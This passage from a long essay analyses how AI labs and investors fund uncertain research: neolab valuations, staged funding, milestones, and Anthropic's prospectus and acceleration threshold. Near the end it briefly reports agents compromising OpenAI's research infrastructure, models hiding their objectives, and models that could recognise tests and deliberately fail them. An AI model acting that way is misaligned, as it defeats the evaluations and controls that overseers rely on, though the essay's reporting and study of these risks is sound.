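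Competition also corrects some mistakes. If OpenAI turns down an idea that works, another lab may try it, and researchers who leave can take their ideas with them. This protects the field more than OpenAI, which would learn of its mistake only after a rival succeeded.

A lab could reduce the problem by funding fewer exploratory projects and giving each one enough compute for a fair test. It could also choose a few of these projects by lottery from proposals just below the cut-off. If they did as well as those just above it, the managers would learn that their ranking predicted little near the cut-off. They would have to compare modest successes, because breakthroughs are too rare to reveal a difference among so few projects.

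### What managers leave out

Chen's interviews also promote OpenAI. The December conversation began with Meta's attempts to hire his staff, and he had good reason to tell ambitious researchers that the company values exploration. The people who complained to the *Financial Times* had motives too, and some had already left the company. Neither side gave figures for how much compute went to each kind of project.

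The managers also choose which examples to give. Chen repeatedly cites reasoning as an unpopular bet that paid off, but he hasn't said how many other unpopular bets OpenAI made in the same years, how much compute they used, or where reasoning stood in the rankings before its first good results. The example shows that OpenAI can sometimes be right when it backs an unpopular idea, but without that information we can't tell how often.

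OpenAI may have better evidence in its own records. Ranking 300 projects every one to two months produces 6 to 12 dated forecasts a year, all made before the results and covering failures as well as successes. If OpenAI has kept the old rankings, it could check whether highly ranked projects did better than the rest. It would also need to allow for how much compute each project got, because the top-ranked projects got more, which may itself have helped them succeed.

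## How investors fund labs whose research may fail

A researcher who can't get enough compute inside a frontier lab can now ask investors to fund it. Since 2024, investors have put billions of dollars into neolabs, new AI companies that raise large sums for research before they have a product or much revenue. Like a lab's managers, these investors have to choose between untested ideas, but they usually have less information.

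The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 neolabs that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of the firm's report. Only 16 of them had disclosed any revenue. Leonis defines neolabs broadly, including robot makers and the French company Mistral, which has annual revenue of about $400 million. Radical Ventures, which has invested in several neolabs, counted just over 40 that had raised about $40 billion. Even the smaller total is far more than the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised before ChatGPT.

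### Three deals

Safe Superintelligence had almost nothing to show investors when it began raising money. Sutskever announced the company in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence, and it raised $1 billion within four months. Less than a year later, investors valued it at $32 billion, though it still had no public research plan. Rojas (2026) reports in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* that the company had released no research or product as of October 2026. It may have made progress in private, but outsiders cannot check.

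Thinking Machines Lab has produced much more. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it and raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had released a product. In late 2025, it sought funding at a $50 billion valuation, but the deal fell through. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced in March that the chipmaker Nvidia had invested an undisclosed sum and that the two companies planned to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, which need about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

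In July, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. The company admitted that Inkling was not the best model available, according to Constantin (2026) in *Thinking Machines Inkling*. By September, the company's sales had reached a rate of more than $100 million a year, according to a person familiar with its finances. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reports that it was then in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with about half the money coming from Nvidia. Those figures came from a backer that had told its own investors about the talks.

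Thinking Machines has shown that it can train a large model and find customers, but not that it has made a breakthrough. Investors were discussing a valuation of about 400 times its annual sales. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that in November the company was still preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, although a third of its team had left.

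Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three long-time Google colleagues to build AI that solves important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion. It had 43 staff and more than 200 individual investors, including Geoffrey Hinton. Dean wrote that AI agents had run over 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on the company's models and systems, and that its staff were at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere. The 5,000 figure counts attempts rather than improvements, and Dean didn't say how he measured productivity. The company has started to share early results with a few other companies, but it disclosed neither its valuation nor what it plans to sell, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round*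 (2026).

### What investors use in place of results

Without results to compare, investors look at the founders' records, who else joins, how much compute the company has secured and how keen other investors are. Leonis Capital adds that companies show investors selected results from internal tests.

A founder's record is good evidence that she can build software and lead a team, but weaker evidence that her next idea will work. Hinton's capsule networks, for example, did not match the success of his earlier work.

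A good researcher's decision to join may be more informative, since she can question the founders about their idea and often has to turn down a well-paid job. But a high valuation also helps the company hire her. An offer of 0.1% of its shares is worth $1 million on paper at a $1 billion valuation and $10 million at $10 billion. Leonis Capital describes valuations as recruiting infrastructure for this reason. When an investor pays more because good researchers are joining, those researchers may be joining because earlier investors paid a high price.

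A neolab needs chips to test its ideas, and bad ideas can require as many as good ones, so a chipmaker that invests in a lab can profit from sales to it even if the research fails. Nvidia owns shares in 34 of the 119 companies in Leonis Capital's data, more than any venture capital firm. Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a lab, which spends $800 million of it on the chipmaker's products. If half of that is profit, the chipmaker earns back $400 million before anyone knows whether the research works. It breaks even if its shares turn out to be worth $600 million, so it can afford to pay more for them than an investor with nothing to sell.

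Other investors' interest is useful only if they have judged the company for themselves. If five investors judge a company independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 68% of the time. If four copy the first, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, even though all five agree. Leonis Capital warns that investors treat a fast-rising valuation as a reason to raise it further.

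### What the price leaves out

A neolab's shares can be valuable even if its research fails, because a larger company may pay to hire the team. Leonis Capital gives Inflection, Adept and Character as examples of AI companies whose teams kept their strategic value when the businesses could not continue on their own. Suppose investors value a neolab at $5 billion and expect a buyer to pay $1 billion for its team if the research fails. That valuation implies a 21% chance of success if success would make the company worth $20 billion, but only a 4% chance if success would make it worth $100 billion.

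Investors can also profit without a decisive breakthrough in what AI can do. Flapping Airplanes, a neolab with a couple of dozen staff, is looking for ways to train AI with less data and use chips more efficiently. Its co-founder Asher Spector argues that making every chip perform 10% better would be worth a great deal because companies now spend so much on chips. He is probably right, though this improvement would not give AI a new ability.

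Flapping Airplanes' valuation rose from $1.5 billion to $6 billion in nine months of 2026, while it had no product or revenue. Suppose success would make the company worth $15 billion and failure would make it worthless. The chance of success implied by the valuation would then have risen from 10% to 40%. To justify that rise, investors would need evidence six times as likely to appear if the research was going to succeed as if it was going to fail. They may have seen such evidence in private. But the new valuation may also include the $1 billion they were investing, and they may have raised their estimate of what success would be worth.

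### The tests that biotechnology has

Biotechnology investors also pay for years of research before they know whether a drug works, but they can judge its progress by agreed tests. A new drug usually goes through laboratory and animal studies, then three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly checks safety and dose, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III usually compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in many patients. Regulators then decide whether to approve the drug. Companies choose the main measures of success before a trial, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards.

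These tests still leave much uncertainty. In November 2026, Phrontline Biopharma raised nearly $40 million, three weeks after presenting early results for a cancer drug. Tumours had shrunk substantially in six of eight patients. With so few patients, the true response rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. Nexithon Technologies' *Seventy-Five Percent of Eight Patients* (2026) argues that investors were paying more for the company's wider research and partnerships than for this result.

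Even so, an investor can compare six responses out of eight with the results of other drugs for the same cancer. Neolabs' technical milestones are mostly private and differ from company to company, so she can't compare Discovery Loop's 5,000 improvement loops with anything at Safe Superintelligence.

### Paying in stages

Investors can limit their losses by paying part of the money up front and the rest only if the research goes well. The *Financial Times*'s Lex column reported in September 2026 that investors commit some of the headline sums in stages or tie them to milestones.

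Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of returning $15 billion and a 90% chance of returning nothing. An investor who pays the full cost at the start has an expected gain of 0.1 × 15 − 1, or $0.5 billion.

Now suppose she pays $0.1 billion first, and the other $0.9 billion only if the project reaches a milestone. Of the projects that would succeed, 90% reach it, but so do 20% of those that would fail. The chance of reaching it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 27%. She pays 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.9, or about $0.34 billion on average, and her expected return is 0.1 × 0.9 × 15, or $1.35 billion. Her expected gain is therefore about $1.0 billion, twice what it was before. The deal could accurately be reported as worth $1 billion, although the lab would get only about a third of that on average.

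The benefit depends on the milestone. The table gives the expected gain for an investor who stops whenever the project misses it.

| Eventual successes that reach it | Failures that reach it | Chance of success after reaching it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 33% | $1.01 billion |
| 90% | 50% | 17% | $0.76 billion |
| 50% | 20% | 22% | $0.44 billion |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | $0.20 billion |

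In the last row, the milestone doesn't help predict success. The investor should ignore it and pay regardless of the result, which leaves her with the original $0.5 billion, so staging adds nothing. If she follows the milestone, she loses money by abandoning good projects at random.

In the third row, the milestone is informative, but stopping a project that misses it is still a mistake. Such a project has a 6.5% chance of success, and a 6% chance is enough to justify spending another $0.9 billion for a possible $15 billion. Ideas that look poor in small tests but work well at large scale would often miss a milestone like this.

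The test also has to come early. If the investor must spend $0.7 billion before learning whether the project has reached the first row's milestone, her expected gain falls from $1.01 billion to $0.57 billion, barely more than it would be without staging. Ideas that need a very large training run have this problem.

Staging also makes it harder for a lab to plan. Radical Ventures argues that the main constraint on neolabs is now guaranteed access to compute for several years, rather than money. A lab that is sure of only a tenth of its funding will find it hard to sign a multi-year compute contract.

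Most neolabs also raise money in separate rounds, which is a looser kind of staging. Mirendil, another neolab, raised $200 million in June 2026 and $1 billion in November (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). First-round investors can wait for news before they invest more, but the price of the second round isn't fixed in advance. If good news raises the valuation fivefold, the same money buys a fifth as many shares. Early investors still gain on the shares they already own, but new investors have to pay the higher price.

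### Which AI milestones are informative

A good milestone is one that projects that will succeed usually reach and projects that will fail usually miss. Hiring 40 strong researchers, signing a contract for chips and running thousands of experiments are poor milestones, because a well-funded lab can do them whether or not its main idea is right. A high benchmark score is better, but Meta held back its Behemoth model despite high scores.

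Investors in a lab like Flapping Airplanes could ask it to train models of several sizes with its own method and with a standard one. An outside evaluator would then measure how much more data the standard method needs to reach the same loss. A gain that held up over a hundredfold increase in compute would be fairly strong evidence. The investors and the lab would need to agree on the comparison beforehand, because otherwise the lab could choose the most flattering one afterwards.

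Some neolabs work on scientific problems where experiments can test the results, such as whether a molecule binds to its target or whether a new material has the predicted electronic properties (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026, *The Neolab Wild West*). Such tests can show that a method works, but not that it will make money. Joshi and colleagues, who work for NEA, a venture capital firm that invests in neolabs of this kind, expect investors to wait five to seven years for a sign of whether it will.

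Leonis Capital suggests different milestones for different kinds of neolab. For labs whose experiments are fairly cheap and whose sales can come quickly, the milestone is revenue within about 24 months, but these labs have only 8% of the money. About 60% has gone to labs with expensive experiments and slow routes to market, including those working on superintelligence and general-purpose robots. Good early tests are hardest to find for these labs. Their suggested milestone is an ability that a general AI lab couldn't copy within one funding cycle, which is sensible, but nobody can check it until rivals have had time to try.

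In *Put a price on research breakthroughs*, Wang (2026) proposes pricing the breakthroughs themselves, which is meant to benefit frontier labs, neolabs and investors. For example, a frontier lab might promise $2 billion for a method that cuts the data needed for training by 90%. A neolab could then earn money from its research without building a business around it. Testing the finished model could also show what the method achieves before the neolab reveals how it works, which would ease Arrow's problem of selling information. But someone would have to describe the breakthrough in advance, so such a prize would suit a known goal much better than an ability nobody has thought of.

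### How large labs differ

OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for some of their exploratory research from sales, and one failed project is unlikely to stop them from raising more money. A neolab with a single main idea may have to persuade investors all over again if that idea fails.

The large labs still depend on investors. OpenAI was reportedly raising another $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue growing very fast alongside even larger losses (Butcher, 2026, *Monday’s Tech & Venture Briefing*). A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that frontier labs have so much debt that a small error in predicting a new model's revenue could decide whether a company survives. He said most investors and colleagues accept this risk because they expect a breakthrough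 soon, namely AI that can improve itself.

### Diversification or mispricing

Neolabs can try ideas that large labs have good reasons to neglect. Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* gives the example of diffusion language models, which produce a whole block of text and refine it, whereas most models write one token at a time. Large labs are unlikely to switch because their existing approach is still working well. Other neolabs work on continual learning, for which Jerry Tworek couldn't get enough compute at OpenAI. If Sutskever is right that a new age of research has begun, this variety of approaches will be especially valuable.

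The neolabs may be less varied than one would expect given how many there are. More than 40 of the founders in Radical Ventures' data came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined, and people who trained together may share assumptions. Several neolabs, like the frontier labs, are also betting on AI that improves itself. A failed experiment helps the rest of the field only if others hear about it, which is unlikely when a company publishes nothing.

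Research worth doing can still be a bad investment if the lab's valuation is too high. Leonis Capital compares a lab valued at $32 billion that needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything with one valued at $1 billion that needs $0.3 billion. If each eventually became worth $100 billion, today's investors would get back about 2.5 times their money from the first and 87 times from the second, after allowing for the shares sold to later investors. If any other outcome pays nothing, investors need a 40% chance of success to break even on the first lab, but little more than 1% on the second.

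Neolab investors as a group could do well even if nearly all the companies fail. To triple the $94.3 billion that Leonis Capital counts as invested, their shares would have to be worth about $283 billion. If they own half of each company, a single neolab worth $566 billion would be enough, which is less than half of OpenAI's reported valuation. But only that company's backers would get the money, and an investor who picked ten of the 119 neolabs at random would have about an 8% chance of having backed it. The total invested could therefore be reasonable even if the prices paid for shares in most of the companies are too high.

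Stock market investors became more doubtful about AI in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Mirendil and Discovery Loop still announced their billion-dollar rounds in late November and early December. These announcements are only weak evidence that neolab investors were unworried, because reports of both fundraising plans had appeared by September, before chip stocks fell.

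The downturn may help neolabs that have already raised money. Chip rental prices were falling by December, and Amit Jain, the head of Luma AI, called this a "welcome correction" for neolabs, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Cheaper chips let a lab run more experiments before it needs more money from investors, but a lab that runs out of money during a downturn may have to stop before it has fairly tested its idea.

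## What labs tell investors and the public

A neolab can raise billions of dollars from private investors without publishing anything about its research. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus describing its business and what could go wrong, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. The first version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, came out on 26 October. It lets readers compare what a frontier lab says in interviews with what it writes when investors can sue over misleading statements.

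### Anthropic's warnings and ambitions

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors, the warnings to investors, in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June, used 38 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Length is a poor measure of candour, though, and Mowshowitz complains that such filings mostly repeat themselves.

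Anthropic warns that it may be unable to train competitive models if it can't get enough compute or fails "to direct our compute effectively across our workloads". In effect, the company admits that it might give its chips to the wrong projects, but the admission is vague because "workloads" also covers running models for customers.

Anthropic is more specific about the total amount of compute it needs. It admits that it has underestimated its needs before, and warns that overestimating them would leave it paying for idle equipment, since some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. Underestimating can also be expensive. An amendment of 2 November showed that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).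 The company mainly blamed $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute ordered years ahead, and $2 billion of charges for matching donations.

Labs order compute years ahead, so they have to guess how much they will need. By the time of the amendment, Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. They include about $161 billion of five-year leases on Google-designed chips, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Those leases come to about $32 billion a year, almost half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But Anthropic can move chips between projects, so the contracts are a bet on AI in general, much like OpenAI's early bet on scaling, rather than on any single research idea.

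Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The prospectus also warns about the risks of this plan. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research" and could undermine that research or the training of future models if they misbehave.

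*Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) collects the passages about biology. Anthropic believes AI will greatly speed up medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". It also says it has already used Claude to discover a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a tool for biotechnology. Both statements are hedged, so neither promises a result. Anthropic presents the discovery itself as fact, but that claim is contested. CNN reported in October that a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen considered an enzyme finding Anthropic had announced, apparently this one, essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying.

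### One warning, revised twice

The most revealing risk factor is about whether Anthropic can tell how fast its own research is going. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the warning. On 26 October, Anthropic said that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". A week later, it added that this had already happened.

The question matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, has a threshold for acceleration. Anthropic meets it if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would make without much help from AI, and AI plausibly accounts for much of the difference. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10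 November, it told them it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before. In it, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. He found no separate announcement of the new decision on Anthropic's website, so people who read only its public posts would have missed something it told investors.

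Even people with access to Anthropic's data disagree about how fast it is progressing. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read an unredacted version of the company's August risk report and calculated that its figures implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also made a broader assessment, based on 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews, which found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. After reading that assessment, Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*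 (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

If experts can't agree on whether research has already doubled in speed, they will find it even harder to say which project will speed it up next. This is partly because much of the evidence, in Anthropic's words, "is derived from lagging indicators", such as benchmark scores, which improve only after the research behind the model is finished.

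Anthropic does make forecasts, however. METR says that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing, among other things, forecasts of measurements for future models. In the prospectus, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Outsiders therefore know that the company has made an important forecast but will find it hard to check whether it was right.

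### What the law requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to describe the material factors that make their shares speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC discourages warnings that could apply to any company, and requires a summary if the risk factors exceed 15 pages.

The legal consequences of a mistake depend on where it appears. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can recover losses from the company if its registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If an executive makes the same statement in an interview, investors who sue for fraud generally have to prove that she knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

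Forecasts are harder to judge because an honest one can turn out wrong. In 1995, Congress created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as plans and predictions. Investors usually can't win a private lawsuit over such a statement if the company labelled it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. They also lose if they can't prove the speaker knew the statement was false.

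But this safe harbour doesn't cover a company's initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) or companies that don't yet have to file regular public reports. It therefore didn't protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus, and it doesn't protect OpenAI, which is still private. Anthropic can use it for many later forecasts now that its shares trade publicly.

Courts have developed a similar rule, which can apply to a first offering. A company can be protected from liability for an optimistic forecast if specific warnings appear next to it, because a reasonable investor would have read both. This gives companies a good reason to list everything that might go wrong. So Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors don't show that its leaders are unusually doubtful about their research.

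A warning can mislead if it describes a problem as only possible after it has happened. In 2021, a US appeals court allowed a lawsuit by investors who argued that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had left its general security warnings unchanged after finding a flaw that exposed users' data. Anthropic's amendment of 2 November fits this rule, because it replaced a warning that the company might miss an acceleration with an admission that it had missed one. It isn't public whether lawyers, the SEC or Anthropic's staff prompted the change.

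MiniMax and Z.ai sold their shares in Hong Kong, where companies must also describe their risks. Their research computing costs were the most useful information they published for judging how uncertain research is. Denain and Wu used these costs to estimate that only a small share of the companies' compute went to final training runs. Such figures give outsiders more to check than a warning that research may fail, which a company can issue without revealing anything about how it works.

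### Where optimism becomes fraud

In January 2025, the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's order, Presto claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, although most orders required human help. Presto also failed to disclose that, for a time, it used another company's technology. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

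Presto's statements were about the present, so the company could have checked them by counting how many orders needed human help. If it had instead predicted, and honestly believed, that AI would handle 95% of orders within two years, being wrong would not have been fraud.

The same distinction applies to a lab. "Our method needs a tenth of the data in our tests" is true or false today, while "We expect this to hold for our largest models" is a forecast. The forecast is harder to judge if the lab makes it after its latest experiments have gone badly. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about opinions in a registration statement, the US Supreme Court decided that an honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. The court also decided that such an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut the basis they would expect it to have.

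It is hard to prove that a manager didn't believe her own claims about research. When a small experiment fails, she can sincerely believe that the idea will work at a larger scale, and sometimes she is right. Courts also tend to excuse vague enthusiasm, reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on it. In Anthropic's video for investors, Dario Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles" if the company does things right, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Nobody could measure whether an age of miracles had arrived, so the phrase is probably safer legally than a precise claim about a benchmark.

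### Checking dated claims

Lab leaders' public statements often mix facts, forecasts and targets. An organisation may set a target that it expects to miss, so a target is not necessarily a forecast. The table sorts six recent claims and gives their results as of early December 2026.

| Claim | Kind | What would count as success | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025: OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI | Belief about the present that implies an undated forecast | OpenAI builds AGI with the methods it had in mind | Not shown |
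| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Forecast | Companies use agents and produce measurably more | First part happened; second part unclear |
| OpenAI, October 2025: AI research intern by September 2026 | Target | AI meaningfully speeds up OpenAI's researchers | Probably met |
| OpenAI, October 2025: automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Target | AI completes large research projects on its own | Not yet due |
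| Amodei, September 2026: within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Forecast | A convincing test or incident shows the ability | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, November 2026: it has met its acceleration threshold, given expected future models | Forecast | Progress runs at twice the baseline, largely because of AI | Disputed |

Altman made the first claim in his blog post *Reflections*, writing that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI has improved a lot since Altman's post, but it doesn't seem to have reached that level. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that even Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers.

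Altman's January 2025 claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI is almost impossible to refute. He gave no date, so the claim isn't false just because OpenAI hasn't built AGI yet. Even if it does, people will be able to argue about whether he was right, because the company has changed its training methods a lot since he wrote. If the decisive method is one that nobody at OpenAI had thought of in January 2025, then the company knew only the general direction when he made the claim.

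Altman's forecast about agents had a date and did better. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, which Parekh attributes largely to its agents for coding and office work. Spending on that scale suggests that businesses were using the agents. It is weaker evidence that the agents materially changed what those businesses produced, though Altman had said only that they "may" do so.

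OpenAI announced the two research targets in October 2025. Altman called them internal goals and warned that the company might totally fail to meet them. Pachocki described the first as an intern-level assistant that would meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers, and the second as a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own.

By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing far more days of work than its human researchers, which meets the first target on a generous reading. People still had to step in often, but interns also need supervision. A stricter test would be how much faster the research itself became, and OpenAI had not set a number for that.

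OpenAI predicted the rough date of a broad ability almost a year ahead, which is impressive compared with its 2017 robotics forecasts. It could also make the result more likely by giving the work more staff and chips. But setting the target did not require knowing which research project would provide the ability, and OpenAI could have met it through many small improvements.

### Reasons to boast and reasons to keep quiet

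A confident lab finds it easier to raise money and hire. Less than three months after Altman's blog post, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. Researchers with several job offers also usually prefer a lab whose leaders seem sure of their direction. If every rival makes confident claims, a manager who publicly gives her best project a 5% chance of a breakthrough may lose staff to one who gives no number, even if both privately think the odds are the same.

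But labs have a reason to keep their forecasts secret, since announcing which idea they consider most promising would tell rivals where to look. Anthropic said the redactions limiting what METR could discuss were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share data on pretraining loss, and he published Anthropic's curve only after OpenAI had published its own. Labs are most likely to keep quiet when a project is going well, so outsiders hear less about the forecasts that interest them most.

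Securities law also gives labs reasons to say little. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, it gave no price or number of shares. The notice followed an SEC rule that strictly limits what a company may say about a planned offering. The State of AI points out that a company that fully describes the dangers in its prospectus gives plaintiffs' lawyers, investors betting against its shares, and hostile senators material to use against it.

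Few critics were satisfied with Anthropic's IPO filing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger to look like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. A prospectus is supposed to inform investors, so this is partly a complaint about the law. A danger to the public that wouldn't hurt the share price could be very serious and still not count as a risk factor.

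Warnings can also help sell a product. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. A company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful, so its warnings don't always go against its own interest. More mundane admissions, such as having failed to notice an acceleration, are more convincing because they make the company look less competent without making its products look better.

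Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. On 17 November, the company expected to sell them at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A day later, it sold them at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX's record $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). One investment manager told Krudy that the valuation was too high given the many unknowns. But the high price doesn't show that buyers ignored the warnings, because they may already have known the main risks.

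A lab's public position can also conflict with its plans. In September, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Two months later, METR found that Anthropic was speeding up. Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down and doesn't plan to do so alone, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. But the company's compute contracts are a better guide to what it will do next than its essays are.

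### Promises about danger

Some public promises require a lab to foresee what its research will produce. Anthropic used to promise not to train an AI system until it was sure its safeguards would be good enough. To keep that promise, it would have had to know before training roughly what the system would be able to do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Kaplan explained the change by saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its rivals continued.

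In November, Pachocki proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which labs can often predict well. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still train a model to do something dangerous, just as OpenAI's reasoning models gained abilities with little change in loss. Presumably this is partly why Pachocki wanted to combine loss with other measurements.

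For such dangers, labs rely mainly on testing existing models. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for models that could help them make new weapons. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a step change in advance.

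There is good reason to share his doubt, because a dangerous project may have many steps that a model has to get right. A modest improvement on each step can take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding, as with test answers that count only if every part is correct. Evaluators who score only completed projects could therefore reasonably call one model weak and be badly surprised by the next. Scoring each step separately would give them more warning, but only if they already knew which steps mattered.

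A good safety record gives only limited assurance about the next model. If each new model had a 5% chance of making a dangerous jump in ability, a lab would still have about a 21% chance of releasing 30 models in a row without such a jump.

Testing can prevent harm from a new ability even if nobody predicted it. If evaluators find the ability after training but before release, the lab can hold the model back, restrict who uses it or add safeguards. The lab would lose money and time, but the public would be safe.

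Frequent testing makes this more reliable. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more calculations. It also set the warning level a sixfold increase below the dangerous level. If abilities grow gradually, a model should set off the warning at least one test before it becomes dangerous. A sudden jump could take a model past both levels between two tests, but evaluators might still find the ability before release.

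The reply is weaker if the model can do harm before the final tests. Labs now use their newest models to do research, and in July agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure without any public release. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this risk. Once the company meets its acceleration threshold, it plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems.

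The reply also depends on the tests working. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Even frequent testing gives no protection if a model can recognise the test and deliberately fail it.
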